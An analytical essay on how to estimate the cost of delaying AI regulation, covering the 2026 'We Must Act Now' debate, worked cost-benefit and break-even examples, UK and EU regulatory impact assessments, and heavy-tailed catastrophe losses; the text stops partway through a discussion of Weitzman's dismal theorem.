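# Estimating the cost of delaying AI governance when harms are uncertain and heavy-tailed

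## What it means for delay to have a cost

A government that might regulate advanced AI has to choose when to act as well as how. It can bind developers now, while the evidence of danger is thin, and risk imposing a costly rule that prevents little harm, or it can wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. Economists have methods for putting a money value on the timing of a policy, and they have argued for decades over how to apply them to climate change. These methods are hard to apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because the worst outcomes that people fear from it are rare and very large, and there is no past record from which to estimate their probability. Such losses may well be heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls so slowly with size that rare, huge events make up much or most of the expected total.

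The timing of AI governance became a public dispute in July 2026, when the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios (2026) printed the full statement, which says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks including large-scale job losses and opportunities including big gains in living standards. The statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, both to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people. More than 200 people had signed by the day of release, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the organisers' announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy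 Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number was approaching 2,000. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, reported that more than half of the first signatories were economists and that nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed. Korinek argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

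John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, made the opposite case on a Cato Institute podcast. He argued that nobody had documented a market failure for a rule to correct. He said governments that tried to steer earlier technologies had mostly stopped them, and he blamed vague fears for the loss of a generation of nuclear power and, in Europe, of genetically modified food. He advised waiting and reacting to trouble if it came. Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, a reply published in August by the Foundation for Economic Education, wanted governments to do nothing until there was clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He also pointed out that every prediction in the letter relies on the word "could". That is a fair complaint, since the letter gives no probabilities, but it is a weaker argument for doing nothing. Nearly all regulation of danger concerns things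 that could happen, and the useful question is how likely and how bad they are.

The dispute is mostly about jobs, which limits what either side has shown. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) objected that the letter names no policy. He thought inaction might well be right on employment, where the national figures show no damage so far, but he also called AI a very severe security threat on which governments must act. Job losses arrive over months and years, so a government can respond while they are under way. Cochrane compares AI with early aircraft, noting that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps and that the industry fixed its safety problems as it met them. That worked because each crash killed few people, and the rest could learn from it. With an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure,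 the first clear evidence of harm might be the catastrophe itself.

### What a government can put off

The letter asks for understanding and for guardrails in the same sentence. A government can postpone binding rules, the legal power and staff needed to make and enforce them, or the gathering of evidence, while it gets on with the others. It can therefore act now to understand while it postpones rules, though the economist Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's essay, found "must act now to understand" self-contradictory.

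Most people who talk about delaying AI governance have binding rules in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law. It calls the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly and evidence about risk comes slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

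The power and staff to enforce rules can arrive well after the rules do. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think-tank briefing on the Bengio report, noted that the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to begin only on 2 August 2026. For that year, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring the duties. Conversely, a legislature can fund an agency, hire engineers and grant the power to write rules years before it wants any rule written.

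Of the three, evidence takes the fewest resources to start on, yet a policy of waiting for evidence is most likely to neglect it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulation should first aim to make AI risks easier to identify and study. It lists fifteen regulatory goals that would help and finds room for improvement in all seven jurisdictions it examined, including the EU, the US and China. It also notes that calls for better evidence helped the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil-fuel industry around 1985 to delay regulation. That history is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any particular person who asks for evidence today is stalling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, likewise holds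 that governments could help by setting up ways for frontier developers to report what they find.

Cochrane's answer is that nothing is stopping the research, and that economists already write more about AI than anyone needs. He has a point about the quantity of research on labour markets, but the measurements there conflict. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo Global Management, compared five measures of how exposed a job is to AI and found that they differed most on the jobs people worry about, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A dashboard that Brynjolfsson runs with the payroll firm ADP shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the overall labour market looks calm. Whether there is "clear evidence of widespread harm" therefore depends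 on who is measuring and with what. For catastrophic risks, much of the relevant evidence is in companies' test results, which outsiders cannot see unless somebody requires or persuades the developer to share them, and supply and demand in academic research will not make it public.

### A worked example

Estimates usually start with expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening this year, the expected loss is $100 billion. The actual loss, however, would be either the full $10 trillion or, with 99 percent probability, nothing.

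The 1 percent is a hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to about a 9.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years, and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 1 percent. Economists have long studied catastrophes whose hazard depends on something the planner controls, such as a stock of pollution. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the idea to AI and adds a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the hazard. The example below keeps the hazard constant, which is surely wrong for AI but makes the arithmetic simple.

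Suppose that a rule on frontier AI costs $10 billion a year, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that the rule halves its yearly probability, p. These are invented round numbers. Without the rule the expected loss in billions of dollars is 10,000p a year. The rule removes half of that, 5,000p, and costs 10. Its yearly net benefit, in billions, is

5,000p − 10.

| Yearly probability p | Expected loss without the rule ($bn) | Loss the rule avoids ($bn) | Net benefit of the rule ($bn) |
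|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −9.75 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 15 | +5 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | +40 |
| 1.5% | 150 | 75 | +65 |

The rule loses $5 billion a year at p = 0.1 percent, breaks even at p = 0.2 percent, and gains $40 billion a year at p = 1 percent.

Forecasts of real hazards fall on both sides of that line. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) for the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter at 1 percent or higher. In the example, the rule would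 waste nearly all of its $10 billion if the chance were 0.005 percent and earn $40 billion if it were 1 percent.

The respondents then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those with access to the language models of mid-2025, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast among those who answered again fell to 0.2 percent, so this one experiment moved the rule in the example from worth having to exactly break-even. Later models have long since surpassed the ones it tested.

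An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives some support to the idea that a rule could halve p. Its median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. In the same scenario, but with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate was about two-thirds lower, at 0.4 percent.

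The same survey also gives reason to be cautious about such numbers. The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent on the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, although most of the experts had not expected this before 2030. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the risk was 1.5 percent by then. Yet the later panel, which Parry and colleagues questioned after that result, still said 0.3 percent. The panels had different members and slightly different questions, so the answers don't contradict each other, but they differ by a factor of five. The forecasts also differ from the example because they include outbreaks unrelated to AI and use a threshold of $1 trillion, while the example assumes a loss of $10 trillion. With a loss of $1 trillion, the net benefit becomes 500p − 10,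 in billions of dollars a year, and the rule loses $5 billion even at p = 1 percent.

A motor insurer has millions of past accidents to count, so it can predict quite closely how many drivers will crash next year, though not which ones. Economists often call this risk and, following Frank Knight, reserve "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has odds that others are bound to accept. AI catastrophe is a case of uncertainty, but some models of AI regulation ignore the difference. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing frontier risks, notes that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, in which society should adopt AI more slowly when a disaster would do more damage, needs some estimate of the damage in advance. It also considers what follows if a regulator greatly overestimates a catastrophe and needlessly holds back a useful technology. In the example, a regulator who believes that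 p is 1 percent when it is really 0.1 percent expects to gain $40 billion a year from delay but actually loses $5 billion.

### The cost of delay and what people confuse it with

The cost of delay is the value of the best plan that starts now minus the value of the best plan that starts later. Value here means net present value, which is the total of all future benefits minus all future costs, each discounted at a yearly rate according to how far off it is. A negative cost of delay means that waiting saves money.

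Climate economists have a procedure for computing the cost of delay. In *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, Sanderson and O'Neill (2020) took a standard model of the economy and the climate, held emissions policy at zero until a chosen start date, and optimized the emissions path after that. They then compared total discounted costs for different start dates. A later start lowers costs early on, when there is no policy to pay for, but raises them afterwards because emissions have to fall faster. For a limit of 2°C, moving the start from 1980 to 2020 raised total discounted costs by about 20 percent at the median.

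One detail of this method fits AI poorly. A plan that is free to start in 1980 is also free to do nothing until 2020, so an earlier start date can never make the best plan worse, and the cost of delay can be zero but never negative. But a government that adopts an actual rule starts paying for it. In the AI example, "starts now" means that the rule is in force and the $10 billion is being spent, so the cost of delay can be negative, as it is at p = 0.1 percent.

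People who argue for speed often quote the cost of inaction instead, which is the loss expected if nobody ever does anything. At p = 1 percent, that is $100 billion a year. The rule would prevent only half of that loss and would cost $10 billion, so a year's delay loses a net $40 billion. At p = 0.1 percent, inaction costs $10 billion a year, but delay saves a net $5 billion. The cost of inaction is above zero whenever harm is possible, even if the proposed rule is useless, so it can't be used to decide when to act. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), a White House analysis by the Council of Economic Advisers, comes closer to the right comparison. It compares the short-run savings from waiting with the later costs, which come from either more warming or a harsher policy to reach the same target.

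Compliance cost is what firms spend to follow a rule and regulators spend to administer it, which is $10 billion in the example. Opponents of a rule tend to cite only this cost, which amounts to assuming that p is zero.

A rule that slows AI has a separate and possibly much larger cost, because cures, output and convenience arrive late or never. Cochrane's examples of nuclear power and modified crops concern this cost. The numerical example leaves it out at first, but it should be added to the cost of compliance. If the rule also held up $30 billion a year of useful AI, the rule's net benefit at p = 1 percent would fall from $40 billion to $10 billion. Some papers use "delay" to mean a late rule and others use it to mean a late technology, and the two are often opposites.

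### When a year's delay costs one year's benefit

If a rule's net benefit is the same every year and delay doesn't change the benefits of later years, a year's delay costs exactly one year's net benefit. Suppose p = 1 percent, the rule is worth $40 billion a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent, with the first year counted in full. A rule that starts today and runs forever is worth 40 + 40/1.03 + 40/1.03² and so on, or about $1,373 billion. If it starts a year from now, the first term drops out and the rest is worth about $1,333 billion, a difference of $40 billion. Any other discount rate gives the same difference, because every year after the first appears in both sums. At p = 0.1 percent, the cost of delay is minus $5 billion, so the government is right to wait.

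One condition is that nobody learns anything during the year that would change the choice. The other is that nothing gets locked in, so that at the start of the second year the government faces the same p, costs and options as it would have faced had it acted at once. Economists call a choice or event irreversible if nobody can undo it, or only at high cost. The Council of Economic Advisers gives the example of a melted ice sheet, which nobody can restore. Similarly, once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no regulator can collect all the copies. A catastrophe during the year of waiting could also be irreversible if it damaged the society that was going to write the rule. Recruitment can have a similar effect for a while. If a new agency needs two years to hire its engineers and the government postpones hiring as well as rule-making, waiting one year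 for evidence means three years without a rule, which costs $120 billion at p = 1 percent.

Rules can be irreversible too, because firms build around them, incumbents come to like the protection, and agencies rarely close themselves. This is why Bengio and colleagues worry about entrenching measures that do not work. If a government could drop a bad rule at no cost, it could start now and repeal the rule next year when the evidence came in, and waiting would have little benefit beyond the first year's savings. Cochrane, citing a lost generation of nuclear power, claims that the effects of mistaken caution last for decades, and Korinek, warning about arriving too late, claims the same of mistaken patience.

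## Standard regulatory impact analysis applied to AI

Before adopting a costly rule, officials in the US, the UK and the EU normally prepare a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits. The analysis usually compares a rule with no rule, but an analyst can estimate the cost of delay, as in the worked example, by running it with two start dates and taking the difference. When British and European officials applied regulatory impact analysis to AI, they estimated the burden on firms in some detail but put no monetary value on the harm.

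### From baseline to net present value

The analyst starts with a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. For AI the baseline keeps changing, because developers may adopt safety measures voluntarily and another government may regulate the same firms first. If developers would have done half of what a rule requires anyway, the rule's costs and benefits are both roughly half as large, and an analyst who ignores this overstates them. The analyst then sets out the options, normally including doing nothing. She lists the effects of each option, puts a money value on those she can, and describes the rest in words. She discounts each year's costs and benefits, subtracts the costs from the benefits to get a net present value, and varies her assumptions to see how much the result changes.

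The rule in the worked example has a net present value of about $44 billion if p is 0.3 percent and minus $44 billion if p is 0.1 percent, over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate with no discounting in the first year. If the analyst considers a $10 trillion catastrophe too speculative to assign a dollar value and describes it in a paragraph instead, only the $10 billion a year of compliance cost remains in the calculation. The net present value is then minus $88 billion, whether p is 1 percent or 20 percent.

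To estimate the expected cost of an AI catastrophe, an analyst needs a probability, and the usual sources don't provide one. *Dark Speculation* reports that modellers in cyberinsurance, a field closely related to AI risk, rely almost entirely on observed incidents and correct their errors as claims come in. That can work for ransomware, but no AI catastrophe has ever produced a claim. The paper also cites work by Callander and Li suggesting that a regulator may find it harder to get private information from AI firms as more of them enter the field.

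### What American analysts have to do

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 2003 manual on regulatory analysis. OMB replaced it in 2023 but reinstated it in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thinks the 2003 text is still useful but too narrow.

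The 2003 circular's guidance on uncertainty is useful for analyzing AI rules. For a rule with yearly effects above $1 billion, a threshold the rule in the worked example exceeds tenfold, analysts should give a formal probability distribution of costs and benefits. Where the science is too uncertain for probabilities, they may present separate scenarios without them. They should list the effects they cannot quantify and, if these look important, calculate how large they would have to be for the rule's benefits to justify its costs. If data are missing, they should consider deferring the decision as one of the options, and weigh what the government would learn against the cost of waiting. US guidance therefore already covers the cost of delay, but only when an agency has a rule to propose.

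Besides their discount rates, the two versions differ in how they treat risk, which matters a good deal for rare disasters. Under the 2003 text, analysts should normally assume that society is risk-neutral, which means treating a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100 billion. People who buy insurance are not risk-neutral. OMB dropped the presumption in the 2023 version, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) notes, and also wanted agencies to display important unquantified effects prominently. Now that the 2003 version is back, analysts may still give extra weight to a catastrophe, but they have to explain why.

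### Britain's 2023 assessment

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) accompanied a government white paper on AI. Officials compared three options with a baseline in which the UK did nothing and the EU adopted its AI Act as drafted in April 2021. Option 1 would have existing regulators apply a set of AI principles with no legal duty to do so. Option 2, which the government preferred, would add a duty to have regard to the principles and a central team to support the regulators. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator with mandatory requirements in line with the EU's. The figures cover ten years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. The last column, calculated from the department's totals, gives the yearly reduction in harm each option would need to break even.

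| Option | Costs (£m) | Monetised benefits (£m) | Net present value (£m) | Reduction in harm, in the department's words | Yearly harm reduction needed (£m, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles only | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Less AI risk and harm | 20 |
| 2. Duty on regulators (preferred) | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Assumed larger than option 1 | 42 |
| 3. New regulator and binding rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High | 900 |

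The only benefit given a money value was the extra demand for AI products that would follow if the public trusted them more. Officials listed reduced harm to consumers as a benefit of all three options but did not put a money value on it. All three net present values were therefore bound to be negative, and the option that did most to reduce harm had the lowest. Doing nothing, at zero, ranked best. The government's choice of option 2 may have been sensible, but it did not follow from these figures. The government argued that option 2 would achieve more than option 1 and burden business far less than option 3.

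The cost estimates also rest on guesses. Officials assumed that under option 3 all 3,269 AI companies and 40 percent of the 431,671 businesses that had adopted AI would act to comply. Under option 2, they assumed that 80 percent of the AI companies and 10 percent of the adopters would do so, and that each AI company's compliance cost would be a tenth of the option 3 figure. They tested how the results changed with the number of firms complying, the number of AI systems per firm, the share of systems in each risk category and the effect on trust, but not with the amount of harm. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, a study for the same policy by the consultancy Frontier Economics, also quantified compliance costs but covered consumer harm only in a qualitative chapter.

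This was a consultation-stage document, and officials said they were working on better figures. Costs are also much easier to survey than harms. But Option 2 needs to prevent only about £42 million of harm a year to break even, which is about 60 pence per UK resident, or about five deaths at the $10 million each usual in US practice. Option 3 needs to prevent about £13 of harm per resident. A minister could have formed a view on either figure, but neither appears in the summary tables that most readers would consult.

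Three years later, Britain still had no general AI statute. In June 2026, Lord Holmes told the House of Lords that the country needed a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Hansard, 2026).

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU faced the same gap when it considered delaying rules it had already passed. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in fields such as hiring, education and border control, and a year later for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates. Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December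 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first duties would have begun. It gives as its reasons that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

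The European Commission prepared no impact assessment for its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It called the amendments technical and said there were no options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared". But it could have compared the postponement with obvious alternatives, such as a shorter one or one that covers only the duties that depend on the missing standards.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates savings of €68–204 million a year. Officials had earlier put the yearly cost of the high-risk duties at up to €100–500 million, plus about €100 million for verification, provided that standards existed. They then asked firms how much more they would pay without standards. Twenty percent expected an increase of over 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent, and the rest gave no figure. Officials took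 an average increase of 34 percent from these answers and applied it to the combined cost of €200–600 million to get the savings.

The average is 34 percent, counting the top group at 80 percent, the next two at their midpoints, and firms that gave no figure at zero. Excluding those firms raises the average to 57 percent and the saving from the delay to €113–340 million, so the Commission may well have understated that saving. All its changes to the AI Act together were supposed to save €297.2–433.2 million a year, including €222.75 million from ending firms' duty to train their staff in AI.

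The Commission gave no figure for the harm from delay. It accepted that postponement could delay the Act's protection of fundamental rights, weighed this qualitatively against the cost of applying rules that firms could not practically follow, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". On safety, it reasoned that the amendments did not change the substance of the requirements and so would not change the Act's effect on deaths and injuries. This is mistaken, because if a requirement prevents injuries every year, starting it a year late allows a year of injuries it would have prevented.

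The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) made much the same complaint while the law was still under negotiation. It said that the Commission could have examined the risk to individuals from delaying the high-risk rules, and that under the Commission's own handbook, officials should compare cost savings with lost benefits. It added that firms which had prepared for August 2026 might now pay twice. The critique doesn't show that the delay was wrong. Without standards or working authorities, the duties might have prevented little harm in their first year, which would be a respectable argument for waiting, and officials could have supported it with numbers.

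None of this affected the Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models, which were already in force. The episode is relevant to frontier AI as evidence of how a government estimates the cost of a delay when it has to do so quickly.

### Break-even analysis

The last column of the British table is a break-even analysis, which works out how likely or how large a harm must be for a rule to pay for itself. If a rule costs C a year, and cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe of size L by a fraction e, it breaks even when that probability is

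p = C / (e × L).

In the worked example, in billions of dollars, this is 10 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.2 percent a year, as before. If the rule also delayed useful AI worth $30 billion a year, C would be $40 billion and the threshold would be 0.8 percent. The analyst only has to persuade people that p is above or below the threshold, without giving a value for p.

American security officials have relied on break-even analysis for rules against terrorism because they can estimate the cost of scanners and border queues but not the number of attacks a rule will stop. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation (2008) applied it to the requirement that travellers entering the US by land show a passport or an equivalent document. They used an insurance-industry model to estimate the expected loss from terrorism in the US at $2.7–5.2 billion a year, depending on how one values casualties.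 By their calculation, the document rule would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 7 to 13 percent. If the terrorism risk were half as large, the rule would have to cut the loss by 14 to 26 percent. Experts on borders and terrorism can at least discuss whether passport checks achieve that.

Willis and LaTourrette could take the overall risk from a model and solve for the rule's effectiveness. AI has no accepted risk model, so the overall risk, the rule's effectiveness and the size of the catastrophe are all unknown. The next table keeps the cost at $10 billion a year and gives the yearly probability of catastrophe at which the rule breaks even.

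| Size of catastrophe | Rule cuts the probability by 10% | By half | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| $100 trillion | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.011% |

Break-even analysis settles an argument when the threshold falls outside the range of serious opinion. For example, a rule that cuts the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth breaks even only if the disaster's yearly probability is at least 10 percent, and few people think it is that high. The analysis settles little in the middle of the table, where the threshold is 0.2 percent, because the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for a similar event range from well below that figure to well above it.

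The method is also easy to abuse. Moving down one row makes the threshold ten times easier to meet, and the formula doesn't determine which row is right. Someone who wants the rule can assume larger catastrophes until it passes, which is even easier if the expected loss has no upper limit. An opponent can raise C by including the value of delayed inventions. A careful analyst would publish the whole table rather than one cell.

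The EU could have applied break-even analysis to its own postponement. During the delay, firms avoid the whole cost of compliance, which by the Commission's figures is €268–804 million a year without standards, including €68–204 million added by the lack of standards. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the duties would have prevented less harm than that whole cost in a year, or about €0.60–1.80 per EU resident.

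### Can the method cope?

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that near-existential risk makes AI rules a poor fit for standard cost-benefit analysis, and they recommend extending the method. Officials can use break-even analysis, reason more rigorously about what they can't quantify, and develop a standard measure of regulatory risk, as environmental regulators have done. They can also treat a rule as an investment that carries options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, which means monitoring how the rule performs and being willing to reopen it.

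This is a fair reply to the view that AI defeats impact analysis altogether. Several of the techniques are already in the 2003 circular, and the British assessment would have been much more useful with one extra column. But Gibson and Tang also want policymakers to err on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle, and that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. In the worked example with p at 0.1 percent, doing so means paying $5 billion a year more than the expected benefit. A government might reasonably choose to do that as a kind of insurance, but the choice would rest on a judgement about how strongly it wants to avoid disaster.

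Other writers use cost-benefit reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finds "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. Delayed benefits do belong in C, but the case is overwhelming only if C is large enough to push the threshold above any p a reasonable person might hold. The size of the benefits alone doesn't establish this, because C also depends on how much of them a particular rule would delay, and for how long.

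Critics of precaution often rely on Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and long-standing defender of cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that he makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks only that regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve it. The exception covers much more of AI risk if one thinks forecasts cannot provide usable probabilities.

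### The decision that nobody reviews

If a US agency proposed a costly rule on frontier AI, cost-benefit review would probably not stop it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, checks agencies' analyses before they publish large rules. Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA formally returned fewer than 1 percent. Many analyses are a few pages of description that staff wrote after the agency had settled the rule, which gives a reviewer little to object to. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact.

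Courts are generally a bigger hazard. Opponents sue over nearly every major rule, and about 30 percent of the rules they challenge fail. However, judges seldom examine the economics closely and mostly check that the agency gave reasons for its choices. One court accepted a rule meant to help prevent financial crises after the agency explained that the benefits were hard to quantify. Sunstein has speculated that even a $600 million rule of that sort could survive without quantified benefits. A frontier AI rule would similarly impose definite costs now to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

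This forecast is about a system that changes with the president and the judges. Under George W. Bush, OIRA rejected rules outright over their economics. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine by which courts deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which may make judges less patient with agencies generally. But a president who opposes a frontier AI rule can more simply prevent it by never having an agency write one, in which case no analyst has to estimate its effects.

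In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) grants that the methods of American regulatory review need work, on discounting for example, but thinks the main problem is procedural. OIRA looks at costs and benefits only after an agency has decided what to work on and drafted a rule. Through this review, OIRA can improve a proposal or block it, but it cannot tell an agency that it has neglected something more important. Courts will not do so either, because they leave priorities to the executive.

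That arrangement would be harmless if agencies always regulated as much as the law allowed, since the review would then remove the bad rules and leave all the good ones. Livermore considers this view of agencies a caricature. Agencies respond to lawsuits, Congress, the White House, interest groups and recent accidents, and these pressures don't direct them to risks according to how much good a rule would do. The system works tolerably for car safety or air quality, where established agencies have long-standing duties. For catastrophic risks, among which he includes advanced AI, agencies are more likely to err by doing nothing, and cost-benefit analysis isn't applied to that choice.

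He proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and of what the government could do about each, including funding research and passing new laws as well as issuing rules. There are precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take worthwhile actions they had overlooked, and under Barack Obama, agencies had to search their existing rules for ones worth revising. OIRA would need more staff, since it already struggles with its current work.

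The European and British cases suggest that Livermore is right about the procedure but not strict enough about the method. The EU case is a stronger example of his point than he had in mind, because officials there had a concrete proposal to delay and still did not assess what the delay would cost. British officials did compare action with doing nothing, as he would want, but doing nothing came out ahead because they left the harm out of the calculation. A yearly review of catastrophic risks that made the same omission would recommend waiting every year.

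## Heavy tails and the limits of expected loss

The worked example gives every catastrophe the same size, $10 trillion. Actual disasters vary in size, and when a few are much larger than the rest, the average loss depends mostly on events nobody has seen. A small change in assumptions about the rarest events can then multiply the expected loss by ten or make it infinite.

### The Pareto distribution

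The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law. It has a smallest loss, m, and an exponent, a, and the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^a.

Suppose m is $1 billion and a is 1.1. The median loss is about $1.9 billion, but the mean, which is m × a / (a − 1), is $11 billion. About 1 event in 2,000 costs more than $1 trillion. Losses above x contribute a share (m / x)^(a − 1) of the mean, so these events account for half of it. If losses had a thin-tailed exponential distribution with the same minimum and mean, the probability of a loss above $1 trillion would be roughly 1 in 10^43, and planners could ignore it.

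The mean loss is very sensitive to the tail exponent. It is $3 billion at an exponent of 1.5, $11 billion at 1.1 and $101 billion at 1.01, although the median at 1.01 is still only $2 billion. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The average recorded loss then never settles as the record grows, because new events keep occurring that are large enough to raise it.

The economist Martin Weitzman called a tail "fat" if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially, but many distributions with such tails have a finite mean. William Nordhaus drew a more useful distinction, between weak and strong tail dominance. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), a planner decides how far from a fault line people may build, first ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in a hundred years and then counting rarer and rarer ones. Under weak tail dominance, the safe distance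 grows but eventually settles. Under strong tail dominance, it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, so there is no best policy. Similarly, as rarer events are counted, the mean of a Pareto distribution settles if the exponent is 1.1 but grows without limit if it is 1.

### What a calm record can show

Suppose an insurer has a record of 100 losses from the distribution with exponent 1.1. There is a 95 percent chance that none of them exceeds $1 trillion, and an even chance that the largest is under $92 billion. If the largest is $92 billion, the record averages about $5 billion, less than half the true mean. If the next event costs $1 trillion, the average rises to about $15 billion.

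Estimating the exponent from the record doesn't help much. The usual estimate has a standard error of about a/√n, or 0.11 with 100 events, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.3. The mean is about $4 billion at the top of that interval and infinite at the bottom. With 10,000 events the insurer could place the mean between about $9 billion and $14 billion. But the same exponent would have to hold for the largest losses, and the danger would have to stay the same while she was counting, and neither is safe to assume for AI.

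The same problem affects the worked example. Suppose the cost of a catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10 trillion and an exponent of 1.1, while p stays at 0.1 percent and the rule is unchanged. The table shows how the result depends on the cap the analyst sets on losses, with any larger loss counted as equal to the cap.

| Largest loss allowed | Average catastrophe ($tn) | Net benefit of the rule ($bn a year) |
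|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion (the original example) | 10 | −5 |
| $100 trillion (roughly a year of world output) | 31 | +5 |
| $1,000 trillion | 47 | +13 |
| $80,000 trillion ($10 million for each of 8 billion people) | 69 | +25 |
| No limit | 110 | +45 |

With the heavy tail, waiting a year costs between $5 billion and $45 billion instead of saving $5 billion, depending on a limit that nobody can observe.

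### The dismal theorem

That calculation assumed a value for the exponent. Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that learning about a danger from limited evidence is enough to produce heavy tails, even if the danger itself is thin-tailed. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption per person is 1 today and an uncertain amount C in the future. Weitzman asked how much consumption society would give up now to have one more unit in the future for certain. The answer depends on the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which is the expected value of one extra unit to the people living then. The poorer they are likely to be, the more that unit is worth. His argument uses three premises.

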